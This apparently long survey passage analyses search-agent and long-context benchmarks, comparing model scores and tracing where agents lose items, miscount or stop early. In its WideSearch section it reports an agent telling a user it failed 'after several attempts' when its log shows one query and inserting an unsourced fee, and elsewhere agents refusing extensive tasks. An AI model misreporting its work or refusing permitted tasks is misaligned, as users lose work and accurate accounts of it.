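### Ko-WideSearch in June 2026

Jeong gave 20 systems one attempt at each of the 228 Korean tables. An agent could take up to 30 steps per table and make several searches in each step.

| System | Membership F1 | Row F1 | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 53.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1% | 52.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
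| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.4% | 45.0% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.4% | 23.0% | 2.6% |

GPT-5.5 found nearly all the rows but got every cell right in about half of them. It completed 44 tables and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, scored within nine points of GPT-5.5 on row F1 and cost $0.23 per table, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's $0.87.

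The systems' scores differed more on harder tables. GPT-5.5's row F1 fell from 58.9% on easy tables to 48.1% on hard ones, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 42.6% to 18.8%. Membership F1 stayed roughly level, probably because most of the hard tables cover easily listed sports seasons.

GPT-5.5's completion rate on Jeong's tables is more than four times o3's on WideSearch, but this comparison overstates the progress. Jeong's tables average 64 cells, excluding keys, while WideSearch's English tables average about 939 cells in total. Jeong also used fixed comparison rules instead of a judge model.

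### What developers have reported since

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot, gives the model's cell F1 for broad searches as 72.8% with one agent and 79.0% with a team of agents. LLM Stats (2026), a site that tracks benchmark results, lists the team's score for Kimi K2.5 on WideSearch and ranks the later Kimi K2.6 first with 80.8%. The developers themselves reported all eight results on the list. Most of the difference between 80.8% and the 5% completion rate from 2025 comes from the switch in measures rather than from improvement.

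Developers now report scores close to the maximum on DeepSearchQA. Moonshot's Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*, lists F1 scores of 95.0% for Kimi K3, 94.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. The card has no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 94.4% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, slightly higher than Fable 5's. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it acknowledged that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. F1 on this test therefore no longer separates the leading models well.

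Kimi K3's average F1 of 95% doesn't show how many of its lists are complete. An agent that misses one item in a set of three, with no wrong additions, has an F1 of 80% for that prompt. If all of Kimi K3's imperfect answers were like this, a quarter of its answers would be incomplete. If its imperfect answers contained no correct items, they would make up only 5% of all its answers. If they were as bad on average as the Gemini agent's in January, about 91% of all its answers would be fully correct. Publishing the fully correct rate would remove this uncertainty.

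Developers do not appear to have published scores on WideSearch or DeepSearchQA for the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, also omits both benchmarks. Its section on agentic search covers Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and DRACO, which grades research reports.

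Comparing scores from different sources can also exaggerate a model family's progress. Claude 4.5 Opus had an F1 of 40.2% in the tests by Gupta and colleagues, so Claude Opus 4.8's 93.1% looks like a gain of 53 points. But Wizwand, another tracking site, lists Claude 4.5 Opus at 80 in *Deep Search Question Answering on Deep SearchQA* (2026). If that score is also an F1, the gain was only 13 points, and most of the apparent progress came from a different harness. Wizwand's list may be unreliable, though, because it gives GPT-5 a score of 79, which matches GPT-5 Pro's result in the original paper, where GPT-5 scored 73.2%.

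### Varying the search engine and budget

OpenRouter, a company that offers many developers' models through one service, has run both benchmarks with the model held fixed. It tested four models with up to four search providers and limits of 1, 5 or 25 search turns. The models saw only excerpts from the search results and could not open full pages or run code, so OpenRouter expects its scores to be lower than those of complete agent products. It used the same judge models as the original papers.

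The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search engine. The last column comes from *DeepSearchQA search results on OpenRouter* (2026).

| Maximum turns | WideSearch cell F1 | WideSearch full completion | DeepSearchQA fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8% | 13.0% | 45.1% |
| 5 | 81.4% | 18.0% | 59.8% |
| 25 | 84.0% | 21.0% | 73.6% |

Extra searching helped far more on DeepSearchQA. Across models and search engines, going from 1 to 25 turns raised the fully correct rate by 25 to 42 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 with the Parallel search engine gained the most, rising from 34.8% to 77.0%, the best result in the test.

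Extra searching usually helped in OpenRouter's comparison, which qualifies Jeong's conclusion that more searching does not make answers more complete. Jeong found that the models that searched most had some of the lowest scores. Qwen3.6 made 66 tool calls per table and had a row F1 of 16.2%, while GPT-5.5 made 33 and had 53.7%. But a weak model may search a lot because it is struggling, so a comparison between models can't show how extra searching affects any one of them. OpenRouter's comparison is better suited to that question.

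The choice of search engine had a smaller effect. With 25 turns, changing the engine moved a model's DeepSearchQA score by 6 to 10 points. On WideSearch, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 21.0% of the tables with Perplexity and 11.6% with Exa, with cell F1 scores of 84.0% and 77.4%, respectively. Many of these runs covered only 100 questions, which gives a completion rate of 21% a margin of error of about eight points either way.

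The ranking of models can depend on the search budget. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on DeepSearchQA when each had one turn, but slightly lower when each had 25, with both Perplexity and Parallel. Price was a poor predictor of quality. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 73.0% of the questions fully correctly at $0.10 per question, while Claude Opus 5 answered 77.0% at $3.32 per question.

On WideSearch, with Perplexity and 25 turns, Claude Opus 5 completed 20.2% of the tables, nearly the same share as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its cell F1 was 68.2%, almost 16 points lower. Some of its answers may have scored zero because the scoring program couldn't read them as tables, as happened with Solar on Ko-WideSearch. This is hard to check because OpenRouter doesn't publish a parse rate.

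In one of OpenRouter's examples, an agent missed half the items and still earned a cell F1 of 62.2%, higher than any single agent's average in 2025. The task was to list abortion clinics near Fresno, California, and the gold table has six rows and five columns. The agent found three of the clinics and got 14 of their 15 cells right.

### Whether full completion is keeping pace

OpenRouter ran GPT-5.6 Sol with Parallel on all 200 WideSearch tasks, so that run is the most comparable to o3's single-agent result from 2025.

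| Measure | o3, 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell F1 | 52.6% | 80.6% |
| Full completion | 4.5% | 16.5% |

Cell F1 rose by 28 points and full completion by 12. Full completion improved more in relative terms, nearly quadrupling while cell F1 rose by about half. The change in failures is more useful to someone who needs finished tables. The gap between cell F1 and a perfect score shrank by more than half, but the share of tables with at least one error or omission fell only from 95.5% to 83.5%.

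Partial scores have therefore moved much closer to their maximum than full completion has. Full completion of large tables rises mostly once errors are very rare. A steady improvement in accuracy would produce the same pattern, so it isn't evidence that developers have neglected completeness.

In one attempt per task, GPT-5.6 Luna reached a cell F1 of 83.4% and completed 22 of 100 tables. A year earlier, Kimi K2 came close to 80% only when scored on its best of 128 attempts, and it completed fewer than 20% of the tasks. Luna's run covered only half as many tasks, and those tasks may have been easier than average.

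The published DeepSearchQA figures don't show whether F1 scores or the share of fully correct answers has risen faster. Moonshot's model card gives F1 scores, OpenRouter publishes only the share of fully correct answers, and the two tested different models.

### How much the models already knew

GPT-5.6 Sol reached a surprisingly high cell F1 of 79.8% on WideSearch using excerpts from a single turn of searching, on tasks for which people consulted dozens of pages. The excerpts may have been unusually informative, but the model probably also filled in many cells from memory. The benchmark's filter against memorised tables relied on 2025 models, so it may have missed tables that newer models have memorised.

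A model could have learned some of that knowledge in the ordinary way, since many sources may give the dates of a concert tour, and some from the gold tables themselves, which are public. Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge extends to June 2026, months after the answers to both WideSearch and DeepSearchQA appeared online, so models of its generation could have seen them in training. OpenRouter warns that memorised answers may inflate its scores, but argues that comparisons between search engines remain meaningful because each comparison uses the same model.

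Memorisation explains less of the results on DeepSearchQA. If Claude Opus 5 had memorised most of the lists, it would have scored much higher than 34.8% with one turn. But the large gain from further searching doesn't rule out leaked answers, because an agent that searches more is also more likely to find them. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam had leaked on Hugging Face alone.

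Anthropic guarded against this in its own tests on Humanity's Last Exam by blocking websites known to discuss the exam, having another Claude model review every transcript for leaked answers, and marking confirmed cases as wrong. OpenRouter describes no such checks for WideSearch or DeepSearchQA. Its smallest budget is one turn, so it has no score for a model working entirely from memory. Running each model once with search turned off would provide that baseline.

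## Finding out where items were lost

If an agent's table of Korean low-cost airlines lacks Aero K, the score falls by the same amount whether the agent never looked for the airline or found it and left it out. A developer needs to know the cause, because a better search engine would not help an agent that leaves out what it finds. The final answer rarely shows which happened. Gupta and colleagues score only final answers on DeepSearchQA and acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell sound research from a lucky guess. The evidence is usually in the run's log, which records the agent's queries, the pages it opened and what it wrote.

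### Following one item through a run

An investigator can pick an item from the gold table and look for the earliest point in the log where the agent lost it.

| What happened to the item | What the log shows | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never searched for it | No query covers the item or its column | Splitting the question more carefully |
| The agent searched but didn't find it | Relevant queries, but no result or page that contains it | Other queries, sources or search engines |
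| The agent found it but dropped it | The item is in a result or page but not in the answer | Better records of what the agent has found |
| The agent entered a wrong value | The row is there, but the value is wrong | Checking each value against its source |
| The scoring program couldn't read the answer | The item is in the answer, but not in a valid table | A simpler or better-explained format |

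*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) classifies errors in research agents' logs. It labels every segment of a run with its stage, such as retrieving or extracting, even if the segment contains no error, so the number of errors in a stage can be compared with its total number of steps. Twenty extraction errors would be a serious problem in 50 extraction steps but a minor one in 5,000.

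### What went wrong in WideSearch

Wong and colleagues read the logs of failed WideSearch runs and categorized the causes of failure, but they don't report how often each cause occurred. Their detailed examples all come from Gemini 2.5 Pro running as a single agent.

In the university task described earlier, the agent split the question incompletely and never searched for deadlines or fees. In the task on economic growth in sub-Saharan Africa, the agent gave up after a search that was too broad. An agent's own account of a failure can be wrong, so it can't replace the log. This agent told the user that it had failed "after several attempts", but the published log shows one query and one page.

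Misuse of evidence is harder to spot. For the question about civil engineering degrees, the agent searched sensibly for Harvard's minimum grade average. The results included a requirement of 3.0 out of 4.0 from the University of Houston's website, and the agent entered it in Harvard's row. An automatic check that only looked for "3.0" in the search results would have accepted the cell, so an investigator also has to check which university the page describes.

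An agent can also enter a wrong value that has no source. When a search for the June 2025 entrance fee at Everglades National Park found nothing, the agent entered $15 instead of marking the fee as unavailable. This looks like the Harvard error in the finished table, but the log shows that the Harvard agent needed to check its source, while the Everglades agent needed to search again or report that it had no answer.

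Some runs fail entirely. The agent may write a faulty tool call, or fill its context window with long intermediate steps or unproductive loops until the run ends. It may also refuse to answer because the question seems to need clarification or the information seems too extensive for a single response. An investigator should count these runs separately before tracing individual items, because a single refusal leaves every row missing.

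### Missing items or wrong cells

Researchers disagree about which losses matter most. Wong and colleagues conclude that missing items are the main problem, because recall was well below precision for every model they tested. The table shows the averages for three single agents.

| Model | Cell precision | Cell recall | Row precision | Row recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.4% | 55.3% | 36.5% | 30.5% |
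| OpenAI o3 | 62.8% | 49.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% | 18.7% |

The same figures suggest that wrong cells lowered scores at least as much as missing cells did. If o3's averages described a single table with 100 gold cells, the agent would have returned about 79 cells, about 50 of them correct, for an F1 of 56%. Adding the 21 missing cells without a mistake would raise F1 to about 71%, while correcting the 29 wrong ones would raise it to about 88%. This rough calculation overstates the effect of wrong cells, because some of them belong to rows that shouldn't be in the table, and unreadable answers lower both average precision and average recall. Still, a gap between precision and recall shows only that the agents returned too few cells, not that omissions lowered F1 more than errors did.

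Jeong concludes that agents are good at finding the items in a set but then fail to fill in their table cells. In a re-run of three systems on Ko-WideSearch, GPT-5.5 identified which items belonged in the set with 85% precision and 86% recall, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so with 71% for both. For whole rows, precision and recall were only 25% to 37%.

"Cleanly" is too generous, because an agent with balanced precision and recall adds about as many wrong rows as it misses, and at 86% recall it misses about one row in seven. GPT-5.5 also did worse in the re-run than in the main test, where its membership F1 was 92.8%, and Jeong doesn't explain the difference.

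A second analysis covers the ten systems for which Jeong had logs of every task, and it classifies each task by the first stage at which the system failed. A system could fail by returning no readable table, then by returning a substantially wrong set of rows, and finally by returning an essentially right set with a wrong cell. Claude Opus 4.7 returned the wrong set in 18% of tasks, wrong cells in 66% and a perfect table in 16%. GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-Chat, which are weaker, returned the wrong set in 46% to 52% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no readable table in 24% of tasks.

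The boundary between the categories favours Jeong's conclusion. A set counts as essentially right if its membership F1 is at least 0.9. In the 34-row election task, an agent could leave out six rows and still score 0.903 if the 28 it returned all belonged. Since every task must fall into one of the categories, that answer would apparently count as a cell failure even if every cell in it were correct. The share of failures caused only by wrong cells must therefore be lower than the published figures suggest, though nobody can tell by how much without the individual results.

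### Why the two findings differ

Differences in model strength explain part of the disagreement. In Ko-WideSearch, where every system gets the same tasks and scoring, the weaker systems more often failed to find the set and the stronger ones more often failed to complete it. Wong and colleagues tested models from 2025, so more of their agents' failures would have been failures to find the set.

*SearchAuditor* (2026), which traces the failures of eight agents on long searches, found a similar shift between agents that searched little and those that searched heavily. Among agents that searched little, 29% to 33% of failures occurred because the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. For the heaviest searchers, the share was 16% to 19%, and more than half of their failures came from mishandling candidates they had found or neglecting conditions in the question.

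Jeong's instructions require closed sets with an authoritative list, and a table entered the benchmark only if a second agent's list of its members matched the first with an F1 of at least 0.7. The agreement is more convincing because the second agent used a different family of model. But the check also removes sets that agents cannot list consistently, so the benchmark probably understates how often agents miss rows elsewhere. Several WideSearch tables are also far larger than any of Jeong's.

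The recall figures also measure different things. A missing row in a five-column table counts as five missing cells in WideSearch's cell recall but only one missing key in Jeong's membership recall. Jeong told the agents to leave unknown cells blank, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for the city populations mentioned earlier. Those blanks count as cell failures, though someone who wanted the populations would consider them missing information.

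Strong agents most likely lose mostly values when a set is easy to list, while weak agents and sets without a good list produce more missing rows. Publishing membership precision and recall for current models on WideSearch would test this. Other studies don't settle it. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) attributes most errors in five of six agents to not retrieving any of the documents that contain the answer, whereas *SearchAuditor* attributes only 22.8% of failures to evidence the agent never retrieved. Neither way of dividing errors suits exhaustive tasks well. An agent that retrieved one of 40 necessary pages would have found some of the evidence, but nearly all its losses would still come from failing to find the other pages.

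In *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of agents on business software, neither kind of loss dominates. The best system, which used the model Kimi K3, failed 101 of 420 tasks. Of the causes of its wrong answers, 25% were wrong values or entities, 24% missing items, 24% extra items and only 4% formatting problems.

### Clues in the wrong cells

Agents may make more mistakes in free-text columns than in columns of dates or names. In Jeong's re-run, the three systems together got 49% of free-text cells right, compared with 58% of dates and 56% of names. Jeong also examined 796 cells that a judge model still considered wrong after allowing for differences in wording. Of these, 328 named the wrong region or district and 269 the wrong person or other entity. The judge checked only names, places and free text, so this count leaves out wrong numbers and dates.

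Comparing cell F1 with row F1 can also narrow down the cause before anyone reads the log. *SGR-Bench* (2026), another test of search agents, reports both scores for each type of error. When an agent searched in the wrong scope, cell F1 averaged 38.7% and row F1 19.2%. When it applied a wrong definition or decision rule, cell F1 averaged 52.5% but row F1 only 7.3%. One misunderstood column can make every row wrong, so a large gap between the two scores is a reason to check the column definitions first.

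### Set size and number of searches

In Ko-WideSearch, neither the size of the set nor the number of tool calls predicted success well. Row F1 was almost the same for the smallest and largest tables, and only about four points lower for tables with 16 to 30 rows. No table has more than 46 rows, so this result may not hold for tables with hundreds.

More tool calls were not associated with higher scores either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made at least 30 calls on 91% of tasks and had a row F1 of 43.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made that many on 40% of tasks and had a row F1 of 52.9%. Qwen3.6 made 947 calls in one run and returned no table. It failed to produce a table on 140 of the 228 tasks, so its low score is mostly due to missing tables and is weak evidence of how well it searched.

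The log can show whether extra tool calls accomplished anything. In the failures that *SearchAuditor* examined, agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive error without correcting it. About 45% of all tool calls in the failed runs came after that error. This helps explain how a long search can end in a bad answer, even though more search turns usually helped the same model in OpenRouter's tests. Counting the new correct items found after each search would be more informative than counting searches.

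### Stopping too early and collecting too much

Gupta and colleagues call the gap between an agent's F1 and its share of fully correct answers the "Last Mile Problem". The gap was about 16 points for the Gemini Deep Research Agent. They attribute it to agents missing obscure items, or finding every item but adding some that don't belong. Based on their figures, about 13.7% of the Gemini agent's answers contained some but not all of the right items, and 10.3% contained all of them plus wrong ones. Omissions were therefore somewhat more common, and some of the incomplete answers may also have contained wrong items.

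GPT-5 Pro stopped too early when asked which major US airports had risen in the punctuality rankings from 2023 to 2024 and had between 77.0% and 81.5% of flights on time in 2024. It found an Excel file that appeared to contain all the data, but replied that it could not open such files. The Gemini agent found the same data but went on to other sources and got part of the answer. A missing tool caused the difficulty, but GPT-5 Pro could have kept searching.

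GPT-5 Pro returned too many names when asked for botanists whose papers are in the Sherardian Library and who had never held the post of Sherardian Professor of Botany. It found the full list of botanists but did not remove the former professors. Gupta and colleagues classify this as a failure to stop correctly. It looks more like a failure to apply the last condition, because a shorter search would not have fixed it. With the log, one could tell this error from that of an agent that kept searching and drifted into related subjects.

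An agent's statement that it has searched enough is weak evidence that its search is complete. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents on websites designed to steer them towards particular products. On its harder tasks, in all 50 failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best one. Successful agents looked at more options than unsuccessful ones, but both frequently stated that they had searched enough.

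A full table can also be misleading, because counting blank cells doesn't reveal missing rows, which need a separate check. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating search agents, gives the example of a table of the swimmer Michael Phelps's medals. The system had filled every cell in the table's 16 rows, but its agents' reports implied that about 31 events qualified.

### Whether an agent can tell how much it missed

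An agent that can't find everything could still be useful if it reliably estimated how much it had missed. Testing such estimates requires knowing the complete set of information. *SeekerGym* treats each document as a complete set. It uses 120 Wikipedia articles, averaging 46 passages each, and 80 survey papers on machine learning, averaging 103. The agent sees a document's topic and abstract and must write search queries to retrieve all its other passages.

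The agent can send up to 100 queries, in ten rounds of ten. A program converts each query and passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns every passage whose similarity to the query exceeds 0.65. Because the program stores all the passages, it can calculate the exact share that the agent has retrieved.

GPT-oss-20b did best on the Wikipedia articles, retrieving an average of 42.5% of the passages, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on the survey papers, with 29.2%. How the agent kept its earlier results made a large difference. Every model did worse with its full search history than with a deduplicated list of the passages it had found. Models did better still when the list marked the position of each missing passage, but a real searcher would not have that information.

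Some passages are hard to reach because of the similarity threshold, so these percentages do not mean that agents miss more than half of what they look for on the web. For example, a query about the acceleration and weight of a Maserati MC12 retrieved three passages at a threshold of 0.60, one at 0.65 and none at 0.70. The subject mattered more than the model. The six models retrieved 10% to 19% of the passages in biomedical articles but 40% to 68% in articles about cars.

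The builders gave every model the same partial collections, made by drawing passages at random from each document, and asked it to estimate what share of the document it had. When the true share was close to zero, all six models tended to overestimate it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often judged such collections almost complete. Four of the six estimated less accurately than someone who always guessed the average.

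The builders then used conformal prediction, a method that turns an estimate into a range based on past errors. They first measured the error for collections whose true share they knew:

error = |true share − estimated share|

With 297 such collections, they would sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 269th, which leaves about 10% of the errors above it. The range for a new collection would be the model's estimate plus or minus that error. As long as the new collections are like the old ones, the range will contain the true share at least 90% of the time on average. This works even for a model that estimates badly, but its ranges will be wider.

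| Model | q for Wikipedia articles | Range if the model estimates 60% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.38 | 22% to 98% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.46 | 14% to 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.74 | 0% to 100% |

All six models reached the 90% target, but their ranges were too wide to be of much practical use. The true shares in the test are spread almost evenly between 0% and 100%, so always guessing 50% would give a q of about 0.45. Only GPT-oss-120b did clearly better.

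The builders propose that an agent stop when the lower end of its range reaches a chosen target. With these models, a user who wanted at least 90% of the passages would never get a signal to stop, because even if the model estimated 100%, the lower end would be only 62% for GPT-oss-120b and 26% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Newer models may estimate better, since the test included older, cheaper ones such as GPT-4o mini. But the ranges may be less reliable in real searches, because an agent tends to find the easy passages first, so the passages it collects will differ from a random selection. The builders have not tested the stopping rule during live searches. The method also needs past searches with known complete answers, which are hardest to obtain for open sets.

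A statistical estimate is an alternative that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery via a Web–Knowledge–Web Pipeline* (2026) uses Chao1, a relative of capture-recapture that estimates the number of unseen items from how many items have turned up exactly once and exactly twice. After five rounds of searching for companies, the method put coverage at 16.4%, while the program had found 19 of the 195 companies on a curated industry list, or 9.7%. The estimate was higher partly because Chao1 gives a minimum for the total, which overstates coverage. The estimate also included companies and other entities that weren't on the list. Although it was too high, it still showed that most of the companies were missing.

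## How models fail to count and combine over long inputs

A model with a whole document in its context window doesn't have to search, but it can still skip items, miscount them or run out of room before it answers. Models fail in all three ways on Oolong, which tests counting and comparing items in long documents.

### Scores by length

Bertsch and colleagues tested 20 models. The table shows six of them, with scores out of 100.

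| Model | Oolong-synth, 8K tokens | Oolong-synth, 32K | Oolong-synth, 128K | Oolong-real, 55K | Oolong-real, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

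Of the fifteen models that accept 128,000 tokens, only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 50 at that length. Scores on short documents were a poor predictor of scores on long ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above Claude Sonnet 4 at 8,000 tokens but far below it at 128,000. Oolong's scoring rule for counts, described earlier, may explain part of the decline in scores as length increases.

Newer models do somewhat better. *LongHarness Bench* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 Oolong-synth questions at 128,000 tokens. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 13 points, too wide to show an improvement on Gemini 3 Pro. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) describes another test at about the same length. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did well on its easier versions, but every model's score fell sharply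 as the tasks became harder.

An Oolong score is hard to interpret without knowing the document length and test set-up. *TrajLong* (2026), which presents a method for training models on long inputs, reports a score of 78.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Oolong-synth. That is three times the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at 128,000 tokens, but the two tests used different set-ups. In *TrajLong*'s own set-up, the training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 52.2 to 58.5.

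### Wrong labels or wrong totals

To find out whether models misread individual texts or lost track of them, Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label next to each text, so the models only had to pick out the relevant lines and add them up. The scores of four models rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. The gain did not grow consistently with document length, and GPT-5 nano gained no more than GPT-5. If labelling mistakes had been accumulating, the gain should have been larger for longer documents and weaker models.

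Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is identifying and aggregating information, not labelling it. The experiment is good evidence that models can't keep count, but it doesn't show that they label accurately enough. Correct labels can't help much when a model loses track of 3,000 lines, because its total will be wrong anyway.

Suppose a model labels 3,000 reviews with 98% accuracy, 1,800 of them are positive, and a program counts the labels perfectly. The model will mark about 36 positive reviews as negative and about 24 negative ones as positive, so the positive count will be about 12 too low. An answer that is off by 12 earns 3% of the marks under Oolong's scoring rule. Labelling errors would be the main obstacle to an exact count, though the model would still name the most common label correctly.

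### Running out of room to answer

Reasoning models use up tokens writing out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-5 nano and o4-mini on the role-playing transcripts of Oolong-real, but worse than random guessing on Oolong-synth. There, it apparently started labeling every text before selecting the relevant ones, and it often ran out of tokens before it finished.

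Bertsch and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, classify 2,400 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and people checked a small sample. DeepSeek-R1 never gave an answer in 56.3% of the traces and stopped mid-sentence in 75.7%. The second figure is higher because the model sometimes proposed an answer and then ran out of tokens while checking it. In 26.6% of the traces, it considered whether the task was impossible or impractical.

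Gemini models had the same problem with longer documents. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro left 64% of the questions unanswered and Gemini 3 Pro left 45%, although the document filled only a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's context window. Google's service returns no text in such cases, so each unanswered question scored zero. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro hit the limit on only 11.8% of the questions and its score rose slightly, which Bertsch and colleagues can't explain.

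More reasoning doesn't reliably help. On short documents, GPT-5 nano did better with high reasoning effort than with low, but beyond 64,000 tokens effort made little difference, and at 256,000 tokens high effort was slightly worse. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that extra effort encourages the model to list a label for every text, which only works if there is room for the list.

On documents of the same length, Gemini 3 Pro was right less often when it reasoned longer. This is limited evidence that long reasoning causes errors, because a hard question can cause both a long trace and a wrong answer. Comparisons between reasoning and ordinary versions of the same model are mixed. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored zero on Oolong-synth, while the ordinary version averaged 40.7. But the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 32B averaged 35.3, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary one.

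Some models refuse the task. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of the total. The newer GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of the total. GPT-5.2 may have attempted the easier questions, so it would probably have done worse on the rest. Oolong scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer, but a refusal is usually better for the user.

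A prompt can also make a model refuse to answer. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested an instruction to say "I don't know" if the answer isn't in the text. When GPT-5 mini's context window was full, the instruction lowered its accuracy at finding stated facts from 89% to 72%, even though the facts were in the text. It also made the model invent fewer answers. The test involved no counting, but if a counting task includes such an instruction, it is worth checking how many questions the model still answers.

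### Miscounting items in plain view

*When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about an agent's own history, such as how many times it opened something in a simulated home. The paper distinguishes access (getting the relevant steps to the model) from aggregation (combining those steps correctly).

In one test, Qwen3-32B read 20 household logs that fitted entirely into its context. It had to count how many times the agent had moved to a new place, first in an early part of the log and then in longer parts. The log stayed the same, so only the number of events to count changed. Accuracy fell from 100% with an average of 14 events to 80% with an average of 53. The same model got 3.7% of comparable counts right for software logs, which were too long for its context and had their middle sections cut. It failed on these mostly because many of the events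 were missing from the text.

A larger set of questions from AMA-Bench, a test of agents' memory, shows the same pattern. Given the complete history, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 78.9% of the questions that involved up to 15 events, but only 32.2% of those that involved more. The event counts are estimates based on database-style queries that a model wrote for each question.

Telling models to list every relevant step before answering helped some of them but didn't solve the problem. It raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 68.9% to 74.0% across 630 questions, but the model still got only 18.9% right on the 37 questions with more than 100 events. It got 62.2% of those 37 right when a program did the counting.

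### Why retrieval misses items

If a collection is too large to read in full, developers often use retrieval, in which a search tool selects passages and the model reads only those. This works well if one passage holds the answer, but counting requires all the relevant passages.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues compared 11 methods on AGGBench, a benchmark of questions about how many entities in a set of research papers meet certain conditions. The table shows five of the methods, all using GPT-4o mini. The core collection contains only the related papers, and the full collection adds the unrelated documents.

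| Method | Evidence kept, core | Average error in the count, core | Evidence kept, full | Average error in the count, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no documents | 0% | 3.9 | 0% | 3.7 |
| Basic retrieval | 4.2% | 3.5 | 0.8% | 2.3 |
| HippoRAG, which first builds a graph of entities | 4.1% | 3.5 | 9.2% | 2.4 |
| Team of agents | 2.6% | 6.4 | 4.4% | 5.5 |
| DFA, the researchers' own system | 62.3% | 2.7 | 21.1% | 3.2 |

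On the core collection, the model that saw no documents was off by 3.9 on average, barely worse than basic retrieval. A low error is therefore weak evidence that a system found the entities.

DFA first resolves any ambiguity in the question. It then filters the passages in several rounds and keeps the discarded ones, so it can return to them if a filter was too strict. Finally, it checks the remaining passages in batches and merges duplicates. For the question "How many papers apply to the legal domain?", basic retrieval missed a passage whose wording was too different from the question. DFA filtered for words such as "legal" and "law" and got the count right.

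Zhu and colleagues' statement that DFA has the lowest errors on the core collection is true of the average error in the table, but basic retrieval has a lower average relative error, 0.46 compared with 0.54 for DFA. DFA did better with a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, but on the full collection it still kept only 49% of the evidence and was off by 2.9.

Retrieval also did badly on Oolong-real. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a word-matching search tool and the ability to run code, with a limit of five steps. With this setup, GPT-5 scored 16 points lower on one episode than when it read the whole transcript, and 18 points lower on two episodes. Five steps are very few for a transcript with dozens of relevant moments, so an agent allowed more steps might do better.

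### Letting a program do the counting

The simplest remedy is the loop described earlier, in which a model labels each item separately and a program adds up the results. This avoids counting errors, but the extra model calls cost money, and the total still depends on how accurately the model labels the items.

Yang and colleagues built such a system, called TallyMem. Before anyone asks a question, it turns the agent's log into a table with one row for each step. A model then translates the question into a query that specifies which part of the log to cover, which events to select, and whether to count, list or group them. A program runs the query over every row, and the model that writes the answer receives the result with excerpts from the log.

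Yang and colleagues also tested the same system without the queries. Adding the queries raised accuracy with Qwen3-32B from 82.8% to 93.8% on questions about household and software logs. On the histories of 99 software repositories, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 49.0%, compared with 39.2% for a model that read the history directly. On AMA-Bench it rose only from 69.8% to 71.1%, partly because a third of the questions led to a usable query and the rest did not. The extra work is mainly annotating each log once and making one more model call per question.

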